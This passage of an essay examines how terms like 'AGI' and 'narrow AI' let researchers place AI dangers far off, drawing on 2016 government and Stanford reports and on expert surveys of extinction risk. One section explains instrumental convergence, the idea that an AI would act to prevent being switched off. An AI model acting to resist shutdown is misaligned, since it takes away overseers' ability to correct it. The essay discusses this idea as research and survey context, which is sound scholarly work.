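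The five verdicts on Astra support this only in part. Three of them give no answer because there is no measurement, and more research would help with two of those. If a team gave Astra the ten-domain battery, *A Definition of AGI* would yield a result within weeks. A careful study of how much work Astra can do would at least narrow the economic question. In both cases the evidence simply hasn't been collected, and Gallie's theory isn't needed to explain that. But no experiment can reveal the right reference machine for Legg and Hutter's formula or the score at which AGI begins, so people would have to agree on a convention.

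Evidence still matters to people who have settled on a definition. Knoop said ARC Prize lacks the evidence to call Astra AGI "yet", which implies that some future evidence would be enough. His organisation is now considering how to test open-ended invention.

The evidence fits the prediction better when the question is which definition to use. When Aguilera Briones applied his framework to evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the performance family of definitions supported the claim that AGI had arrived. The psychometric and skill-acquisition families did not, and the result for the economic family was inconclusive. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and nobody has yet repeated the exercise independently. In that period, the best competition entry on the private ARC-AGI problems had scored 24%. A year later, Astra played a harder version almost perfectly, but the organisation that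 runs the test still did not call it AGI. It had good reasons, but the theory also predicts that disagreement will persist even when the evidence changes enormously.

A benchmark probably couldn't settle the argument between Agüera y Arcas, who considered mastery of language enough for AGI, and Goertzel, who thinks current models lack a creative spark. They mostly agree about what these models do, but they disagree about which human ability matters most, partly because they admire different things.

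Still, "without end" is probably too strong for AGI. If a system could do every paid job, match an educated adult in all ten domains and learn anything new with no more practice, data or energy than a person needs, it would satisfy nearly every definition discussed here. The remaining objectors would mostly be people who use "AGI" to mean a conscious mind. No comparable example would end the argument about what makes something art. At the other extreme, no one thinks a pocket calculator is AGI. The dispute over AGI is hard to resolve because existing systems are in between, far beyond people in some respects and well behind them in others, so the verdict depends on which respects count.

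Gallie also thought that the rival parties to such a dispute appeal to a shared example. For AGI that example is presumably the human being, but the definitions use different ones. *Levels of AGI* uses an unskilled person for its lowest tier and the median skilled adult for the next. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, ARC Prize uses a member of the public who managed to finish the level, and Bennett uses a working scientist. Each choice moves the threshold, sometimes by a great deal. Two researchers can hold exactly the same view of Astra and its dangers, yet one sincerely says that AGI is a long way off because she has the scientist in mind, while the other says that it is already here because he has the unskilled adult in mind.

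## How the label keeps everyday AI research apart from distant dangers

A researcher who thinks AGI is a long way off will probably think the same of its dangers. According to the hypothesis about reassurance, the vocabulary makes this easier in four steps. First, researchers give a distant goal a name, such as "strong AI" or "AGI". Second, people who write about the worst dangers of AI, such as human extinction, attribute them to machines of that name. Third, researchers call the systems they build today "narrow". Finally, when asked whether their work is dangerous, they can answer that the danger comes from strong AI, which they don't work on.

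Researchers who say that general intelligence is "not what we do" can be honest, and they may be correct. But their answer describes the systems they build, when the question may be about where their research could lead. The people who improved neural networks for labelling photographs around 2012 were not building general intelligence, but others developed the same methods into language models.

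The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this kind of line-drawing boundary-work. In a 1983 article he described how scientists separate their work from neighbouring activities when they have something to gain, such as authority, money or freedom from outside control. One of his examples came from the early 1980s, when US officials feared that open research was helping the Soviet military. A National Academy of Sciences panel accepted that there was a danger, but attributed it to technology with military uses rather than to basic research, and argued against tight controls on universities.

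The division between narrow AI and AGI could protect AI researchers in a similar way. Basic researchers could leave the military problem to engineers, but AI researchers who say the danger lies in AGI are still placing it in their own field's future. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that human-level intelligence was AI's original inspiration, and he thinks this goal attracted most researchers for the first sixty years. People can't easily disown the goal that brought them into the field, which may be why AI researchers tend to say the danger is decades away rather than somebody else's job.

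### The White House report

In October 2016, the Obama White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report defined General AI, or AGI, as a "notional future AI system" that seems at least as intelligent as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It described a "broad chasm" between AGI and the narrow AI of the day, and said that decades of attempts to reach AGI by expanding narrow systems had made little headway.

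They then used the distinction to respond to the fear that superintelligent machines could gain control of critical systems, and that people could lose control of their destiny or die out. They noted that science fiction had long dealt with this scenario. They judged that worries about "super-intelligent General AI" concerned the long term and should hardly affect what the government did in 2016. All four steps of the mechanism appear within two pages.

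The officials also argued that, in the near and medium term, the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. They said it should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and pay for research on more advanced systems and how to manage them. If they were right, policymakers don't need to know when AGI will arrive.

This argument depends on how long the preparations would take. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) presents the opposing view, that making smarter-than-human systems turn out well will probably take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does. Yet it gives a later estimate for the arrival of human-level machines than AI scientists tended to give. A government that accepted the need for decades of preparation would have paid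 for far more safety research in 2016 than one that thought the fears were groundless, so their policies would have differed at least in scale.

The officials were also more confident about the date than their evidence allowed. In their covering letter, they wrote that machines were very unlikely to match the breadth of human intelligence within 20 years, and in the main text they cited a consensus among private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away. Yet in a footnote they gave the range of expert opinion as 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries in the future.

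The document is only indirect evidence about researchers, because officials wrote it and were passing on what experts had told them. It does show that the distinction had spread from AI research into government and become a reason for setting priorities. MIRI, in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), called the result "very promising" because it acknowledged the debate about risk and recommended long-term research. MIRI is a research institute that had warned about smarter-than-human AI for years, so it had little reason to welcome a report that dismissed the risk. By contrast, Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected that the officials had compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He guessed that they knew this was too low and wanted to avoid alarming the public.

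PCMag took the message as reassurance, running the headline "White House: We're researching AI, but don't worry about killer robots" (Mlot, 2016). Obama told Wired, in an interview quoted by the World Economic Forum (2016), that most people were worrying about their jobs and not spending much time worrying about the singularity, the point at which machines far surpass human intelligence. If the officials did use "General AI" to reassure anyone, it was mainly outsiders, the people such terms should worry if the hypothesis is right.

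### The Stanford panel

A panel made up mostly of AI researchers had spoken more directly the month before, in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). The 17-member panel was the first for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford University project meant to review the field every five years for at least a century. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, and that nobody was likely to in the near future. It also found that no "general purpose" AI existed and that each application took years of specialised work.

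The word "imminent" makes this a modest claim, especially since the panel considered a typical North American city up to 2030 and left out military uses. But in their overview, the members wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon and was probably not even possible. That claim is far bolder, and it is hard to test because they didn't specify what a robot would have to do to count as superhuman.

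The Stanford panel associated the frightening machines with films and novels, so it mainly separated engineering from fiction and did not need the term "AGI" to do so. It explicitly rejected the idea that general intelligence is a separate kind of thing. In its view, a pocket calculator and a human brain are both on a multidimensional spectrum of intelligence and differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that researchers feel safe because the danger is in a separate category, since the panel denied that there was one and was still at least as calm as the White House.

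The members warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, it could slow AI's development or drive it underground, and they called inappropriate regulation "a tragic mistake". This concern for protecting their field fits Gieryn's account of boundary-work well, with or without the word "AGI". But they drew the boundary without claiming that present AI was harmless. They expected it to displace some workers, saw a risk of unjustified surveillance and discrimination, and accepted that people could use it to do harm. GeekWire summed up the message as an end to "Terminator" nightmares for at least 15 years, along with the loss of some current jobs.

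### Etzioni's poll and the reply

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the risk from machines much smarter than people. Oren Etzioni, a member of the Stanford panel and chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the press coverage was misleading and wanted data. In March 2016 the AAAI, a scholarly society for AI, sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for significant and sustained contributions to the field.

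AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reproduces the survey question. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked the fellows when they thought we would achieve it. Eighty of them, or 41%, answered.

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
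| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He drew this conclusion from the table by treating anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that the survey had asked the fellows about a date and had not mentioned a threat. Russell had taken part and had chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni counted him among the experts who were not worried about superintelligence, although he was worried about it.

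Bostrom, by contrast, had asked about harm when he surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. They also found no contradiction between Etzioni's dates and Bostrom's, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents gave human-level intelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving within 25 years. A longer analysis accompanying their article reached the same conclusion, according to FHI, the Oxford institute with which Dafoe was associated.

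Their other main argument was that a distant danger can still deserve attention now, as most people accept for climate change. They also warned about expert confidence. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is only one case, and the White House officials gave an opposite example. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty years. Since experts have been wrong in both directions, there is reason to distrust the exact dates but not to expect early ones.

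Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll showed. Etzioni was also right that it was decent evidence that senior researchers did not expect superintelligence soon. Of the 80 fellows who answered, 74 said more than 25 years or never, though another 113 did not answer. But the poll was no evidence of how dangerous they thought superintelligence would be. "More than 25 years" covers both 2045 and the year 3000, and people could choose it whether they were very worried about the problem or had never thought about it. The poll also provided little evidence about AGI, because a machine can match most people long before it is much smarter than the best of them.

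Dafoe and Russell exaggerated when they suggested that Etzioni could as easily have written that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable". The fellows in that 75% expected it to happen, which is a weaker claim.

In his response of 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended the poll as unique data and said the White House report had eased his concern about the media's treatment of Bostrom's work. He didn't explain how a question about dates could measure a threat. By 2019, when AI Impacts consulted the article, it had a milder headline, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", which still went beyond the data.

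In this exchange, Etzioni rather than the fellows gave the clearest example of the four-step answer in any of the 2016 documents. Even his own position did not rest on that answer alone. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes his earlier argument that people who fear AI wrongly equate intelligence with autonomy. On this view, a very intelligent machine need not act on its own. That argument might be mistaken, but it does not depend on dates or on labels such as "superintelligence".

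### Comfort or embarrassment

Nils Nilsson, who devised the employment test, thought that researchers avoided ambitious AI because it embarrassed them. He titled his 2005 paper on the test *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, evidently expecting some readers to scoff. In a passage reproduced by the programmer Ciro Santilli, Nilsson complained that concern for "respectability" had had "a stultifying effect" on some researchers. He heard them say that people used to criticise AI for its "flossiness", and that after making solid progress they shouldn't risk their good name. As a result, he thought, they had concentrated on "weak AI", which provides aids to human thought, and turned away from "strong AI", the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence. His weak AI is close to Searle's, but his strong AI is a kind of research rather than a claim about minds, as Searle's is.

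The embarrassment came from many failed predictions, including Simon's about chess, and from the sometimes scathing criticism of colleagues in other parts of computer science. Edsger Dijkstra, one of the most eminent, wrote in *A somewhat open letter to Nils J. Nilsson* that he considered automatic theorem proving "a respectable branch of AI", and that this was about the best he could say for the field. Even success did not always make people want the label. The Stanford panel noted that critics dismissed IBM's Deep Blue as brute force after it beat the world chess champion in 1997, and that IBM's own detailed paper on the machine never uses the word "intelligent".

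By the early 2000s, most published AI work was already far from the popular expectation that AI would mean machines that behave like people. Sweeney (2003), in *That's AI?*, surveyed the leading textbooks and found that 987 of the 996 AI references she examined, or 99%, were about getting computers to follow ideal mathematical behaviour. Her count does not show why. Researchers may have been protecting their reputations, or they may have chosen problems they could solve. But they had moved away from human-like machines before "AGI" was in general use, so the term cannot have caused the separation.

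A researcher may say little about AGI because the label comforts her or because it embarrasses her, and it is hard to tell which. The difference should show in when she uses the word. If it comforts her, she will bring it up when someone asks about danger, since that is when it helps. If it embarrasses her, she will avoid it then too, and also in grant applications and job interviews, where nobody is asking about danger. Anonymous surveys should also help, because a comforted researcher would be just as calm in one, while an embarrassed researcher might admit to more ambition or more worry than she shows her colleagues.

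Another test is what happened once companies began raising large sums to build AGI. Embarrassment about the term should have faded and its use should have spread, as it has at least among the frontier laboratories. OpenAI, for example, put AGI in its Charter in 2018. Comfort depends on AGI seeming far away, so investment would reduce that comfort only if it made AGI seem closer.

On this evidence, both effects were probably real, in different settings. The 2016 documents are better evidence of comfort, because they raised the frightening scenario in order to answer it. Nilsson's account is better evidence of embarrassment, because he described colleagues who were protecting a reputation and he did not mention danger. Stigma could also have produced false reassurance. If capable researchers avoid a subject because it looks foolish, few of them will study its risks, and outsiders may mistake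 their silence for a considered opinion that there is nothing to fear.

### The loss of the line between narrow and general

The four-step answer works only as long as researchers can truthfully call their own systems narrow, as they could in 2016. The National Science and Technology Council explained in a footnote that narrow AI was a set of separate problems, each seeming to need its own methods, so it had not been feasible to generalise any one solution into broad intelligence. The Stanford panel relied on the same fact when it said that each application took years of careful construction.

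General-purpose language models ended this. A single model, trained first to predict text, can translate, write software, summarise a contract and discuss a medical diagnosis. In 2016 each of these would have been a separate project. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), contrasts language models with earlier systems such as AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He argues that developers trained all of these systems for a particular purpose, but that the generality of language models came as a surprise. He concludes that AGI has arrived, which is a stronger claim that depends on level of ability as well as breadth. But even someone who rejects his conclusion would find it hard to call such a model narrow.

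The White House report itself contained a hint of this. It described machine learning as a general approach to solving many different problems, given data about them. So the method was already general, although the systems people built with it were not. Anyone who judged the distance to AGI only by finished products would have missed this.

A researcher can still say that her model isn't AGI, perhaps because it has no lasting memory or needs too much data to learn. But this treats AGI as a later stage of the work she is already doing, no longer as something separate, and the next version of her model may bring it closer. She can also attribute the danger to "superintelligence" and, as before, exclude present systems. That would keep the form of the four-step answer, though it should be less comforting if she believes her own work leads to superintelligence.

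A simpler explanation for researchers' calm in 2016 is that the machines were weak. Image-recognition systems had cut their error rate on one popular test from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of about 5%. But the same kind of system could label a picture of random noise as a particular object with high confidence. Automatic translation had only recently become usable. A sensible person who knew these facts, but had never heard the term "AGI", would not have expected such systems to take over the world. On this explanation, "narrow" was an accurate label, and researchers were calm because of the systems' limits rather than the label itself.

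The Stanford panel supports this reading, because its members were calm without treating general intelligence as a separate kind of thing. But weak machines cannot be the whole explanation either, because Russell was looking at the same machines and was worried. He gave the same answer as most of the fellows about when superintelligence would come, but he disagreed with Etzioni about whether a danger more than 25 years away called for work in the present. If the label had any effect on researchers, it probably made it easier for them to conclude that a distant danger was not their problem.

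Changes since 2016 are hard to interpret for the same reason. The models that blurred the line between narrow and general AI were also far more capable than earlier ones. If researchers became more worried when these models appeared, it could equally be because the label no longer reassured them or because they had simply noticed what the new models could do.

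## What surveys of AI researchers show about the reassurance

A survey can show how far away researchers think AGI is, how much they worry about AI, and whether the two are related. It is harder to show that the name is responsible for the reassurance, and nobody seems to have tested this directly in an experiment. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, came closest by asking about almost the same future in two ways.

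### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. It asked some of them when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about the "full automation of labor", according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Under the question's definition, reproduced in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and labour is fully automated once that is true of every occupation. AI Impacts asked participants to ignore the advantages of simply being human, as in jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

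Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to take over every occupation at once or very soon afterwards. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but of full automation of occupations only by 2116.

The gap appears in more than one survey. The 352 respondents to the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), put full automation 122 years away, much later than HLMI. The newest figures come from a round that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 e-mail addresses, that about 10% replied, and that 1,580 remained after the group removed people invited by mistake.

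| Survey | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of full automation by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expect to have machines that are better than people at everything and then leave them unused for several generations. Slow employers and cautious regulators can't explain the delay, because the question was about feasibility. He notes that the gap also confused the people who ran the survey, and Portfolio reports that they still aren't sure why it exists.

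The earlier questions may explain part of the gap. Before asking participants for a date for full automation, AI Impacts asked them when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It also asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably choose a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Because the earlier questions differed as well as the definitions, the gap doesn't come only from the definitions' wording. But the two definitions describe nearly the same machines, so most of the gap probably comes from how AI Impacts asked.

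If the hypothesis about reassurance were right, researchers should have given later dates for HLMI, because it is closer to the term AGI and should have made the machines seem more remote. Instead, they gave later dates when they had been thinking about familiar jobs. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because neither question used the word "AGI" and "full automation of labor" is hardly everyday language either.

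Using the latest figures, one official could say that researchers expect human-level machines in 18 years, another could say 74 years, and both could cite the same survey. A single date for "AGI" means little unless the forecaster also says what people were asked. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to both questions and suggests saying that surveyed experts see a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This is harder to quote than a single year, but it shows the disagreement in the answers.

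Even the abbreviation "HLMI" has different definitions in different surveys. In a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stood for "human-level machine intelligence", which machines reach when they can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could meet that standard while people were still better at nearly a tenth of the tasks, but they would not count as HLMI under AI Impacts' definition. A chart that combined the two sets of forecast dates would make a difference in definition look like a change of opinion.

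### Field's survey of 111 experts

AI Impacts' dates show how far off researchers think these machines are, but not whether that distance reassures them. Field (2025) asked about this more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) He e-mailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

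Of these experts, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". This is almost exactly the attitude insiders would have if the hypothesis were true. But Field defined AGI for participants as systems better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, so some participants might have thought a weaker machine was close.

However, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. (Field gives 77% elsewhere in the paper.) If the same people answered both questions, at least about a fifth of them thought AGI was too far off to worry about and still wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. But it is easy to agree that researchers should be concerned, and 43% also said that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated.

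People who thought AGI was too far away were somewhat more likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was 0.33 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so one answer accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. The hypothesis predicts a link like this, but the link could also arise because some people have technical reasons to expect slow progress.

Field put more emphasis on what experts had read. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some sub-goals, such as self-preservation. A system whose goal is to win a chess tournament can't win if someone switches it off halfway through, so it has a reason to prevent that even though nobody programmed it to fear death. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of the idea, but his detailed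 results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

Experts who knew the idea less well were more likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. This is possible, but the correlation was only -0.23, and familiarity was almost unrelated (0.09) to agreeing that researchers should be concerned. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers know these terms because of their work, and many of them probably chose that work because they were worried. Even ten such people in a sample of 111 could produce some of the correlation.

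These results don't show that vocabulary reassures anyone. Field measured knowledge of technical ideas, not the effect of calling a machine "AGI". If anything, experts who knew more of the specialised vocabulary were more worried, and knowing it had no clear connection with thinking that AGI is too far away.

Field's survey included a small experiment in which participants were randomly assigned one of four texts: a warning by Stuart Russell, an older one by Bill Joy about technology in general, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, or a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show that the readings had caused it. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text. The texts also differed in argument, tone and author, so even a large effect would not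 have shown that the word "AGI" caused it.

In the best example of the reassurance in Field's data, an expert who was asked what people most often get wrong about catastrophic risk from AI wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" The question did not mention general AI, but the expert brought it up to explain why the concern was misplaced, much as in the four-step answer of 2016. Another respondent made nearly the opposite complaint, that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about today's language models.

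### Doubts about current methods

Many researchers share the first expert's technical opinion. Only 27% of Field's participants agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Academics and industry staff were both sceptical on average, while safety researchers leaned towards agreeing.

Similar doubts persisted in October 2026, when the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, says that 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. This is an easier standard than Field's,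 so we can't tell from the two surveys whether confidence in current methods has risen or fallen.

People who think AGI needs a breakthrough no longer seem certain to expect a long wait or to be calm about the risks. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. 30.4% found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that an AI system able to improve itself could be a major risk to humanity within five years. The respondents who found this plausible must include at least some of those who thought AGI needed a breakthrough. The sample was small, and Cybernews ran the survey a few weeks after the launch of GPT-6 Astra and a very public argument about extinction, which may have affected the answers.

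### Insiders who are alarmed

Insiders were voicing alarm publicly before that argument was made. In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories. They attributed the danger to "AI", the ordinary name for their own field and products, when they could have used "AGI" or "superintelligence" to make it seem more distant.

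AI Impacts' surveys are better evidence about ordinary researchers than a public statement, which gives no information about the people who didn't sign it. Respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio, the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. This doubling may reflect only a modest shift in opinion, because people tend to choose round numbers. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

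Researchers also disagree widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to this question from 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. An average of such answers does not describe a typical researcher. A more informative figure is the 51% of respondents in 2024 who gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 10%. The combined forecast in the same survey put HLMI 18 years away, so many researchers evidently did not think the danger was negligible just because HLMI was that far off.

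Other results make these researchers seem less alarmed. Portfolio reports that only 3% of respondents in a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. This is probably the University College London poll of 4,260 researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024 and described in Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). The two findings are compatible, because someone can see a 10% chance of disaster and still think more often about misinformation or surveillance. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% were seriously concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% who were seriously concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals.

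Despite their concern, researchers disagreed about whether AI development should slow down. When AI Impacts asked what pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster progress, 34% chose slower progress and 29% chose the current speed. Opinion may have shifted since then. Nearly 40% of Cybernews' respondents favoured slowing development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, though this figure may come from the same survey, with two answers added together.

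AI could also be dangerous before AGI exists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 risks, including cyberattacks, false information and the concentration of power. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of these had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" could mean $100 billion in financial losses, which is far less severe than extinction. Still, a researcher who accepted these estimates could take little comfort from believing that AGI was decades away.

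### Academics and laboratory staff

The most dramatic warnings come from people at AI labs. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models with human values, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

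The non-profit Palisade Research then published interviews with twelve current and former laboratory staff. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%, a risk he considers absurdly high. By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace, and Altman had agreed with him. Irving thought calling for a slower pace was not enough, because the companies could stop on their own.

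None of this shows what the typical employee believes. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to take part, and that safety teams are over-represented. The companies may also gain from talk of how powerful their products are. Coxon insisted that the fear is "not a marketing stunt", but Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

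Large surveys don't fill this gap. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents staff of frontier companies, because these companies publish less and less in the conferences and journals where it finds participants. Field's industry group had only 18 people and was not limited to frontier laboratories. Its members were about as likely as the academics to think AGI is too far away to matter.

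In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) compared the two groups more closely by interviewing 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, and nine were at universities. The interviewers asked about AI that does AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. Academics were more sceptical than laboratory staff that this would lead to explosive growth. Even so, 20 of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, and those 20 must include at least four of the nine academics. Researchers can apparently doubt that progress will explode and still think the attempt is dangerous.

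Only two participants disliked the term "intelligence explosion", and both were at universities. One of the frontier company scientists defended an even more dramatic word, saying that "though it is mocked, the term singularity is good", and used it for an event beyond which nothing can be foreseen. This fits Nilsson's account of embarrassment better than the hypothesis about comfort, since the academics were avoiding a grand term and the company scientist was using one to express how serious the matter was. But this evidence comes from only three people, and the interviewers had found seven participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion".

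"This is not AGI yet" probably still reassures some academics. Two years ago that attitude was common, and a sizeable minority of researchers still expect a long wait. But nearly half of Cybernews' respondents thought AGI was already here or less than two years away, and they can't take much comfort from the word "yet". Laboratory staff who believe what Coxon and Hubinger say should take even less. Coxon applied the strongest term in the vocabulary to his two former employers' current project, accusing both of racing "straight to self-improving superintelligence".

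However, Coxon did not think everyone around him shared his fear. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel locked in a race. If he is right, some of the people closest to the technology are still calm. This could be because of the label, because they trust their employer's safeguards, or because they are too busy to think about it, and nobody has yet surveyed them to find out which.

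## How the public hears "AGI" and "superintelligence"

Coxon's warning about "self-improving superintelligence" reached many people who had never seen a definition of "superintelligence". AI researchers disagree about such terms but usually know what the disagreement is about, while outsiders mostly have to guess what the terms mean. According to the second half of the hypothesis, the terms worry outsiders more than a plain description of the same technology would.

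A direct test of the hypothesis has to change only a single word. Some experiments do this, but others compare whole messages that differ in what the machine does, whom it harms and how soon.

### Reading a term without a definition

The words in each term offer some clues to how the public might hear it. "Human-level AI" compares the machine with humans, and "super" suggests that it is better than something, presumably us. "General" is much less informative. In ordinary English it can mean broad, as in "general knowledge", or unspecialised, as in "general store", and neither suggests danger or a particular level of ability. People could take "strong AI" to mean AI that is powerful, robust or just good. Judging by the words alone, "superintelligence" should worry people more than "AGI" does.

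In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised research on why some hazards worry people more than others. Participants rated technologies and activities on qualities such as how new and how controllable they were. Two groups of qualities explained much of the pattern in the ratings. The first, which he called dread, is how uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal a hazard seems. The second, unfamiliarity, is how new, invisible or poorly understood it seems. Nuclear power scored high on both. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, ranked it the riskiest of 30 technologies and activities. Experts ranked it 20th, because their rankings followed estimates of annual deaths much more closely. Dread predicted how risky laypeople thought a hazard was, and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, better than unfamiliarity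 did.

The word "superintelligence" probably fills people with dread, because a machine that can outthink everyone sounds hard to control. "AGI" is unfamiliar, but nothing in the name suggests a catastrophe. Most of the dread would probably come from the idea rather than the name, because a plain description of a machine that could outwit every government is likely to frighten people too.

People can also take a term's meaning from films and the news. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, speculated that stories with AI villains might shape people's fears. In their survey of 1,099 US adults, part of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) project, people who thought reality matches science fiction saw only slightly more risk in AI. That belief was more strongly linked to trust in AI and positive feelings towards it. These are only correlations,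 and people who like AI may enjoy science fiction more. But they give little reason to think that a term becomes frightening because it reminds people of films.

### "AGI" before "human-level AI"

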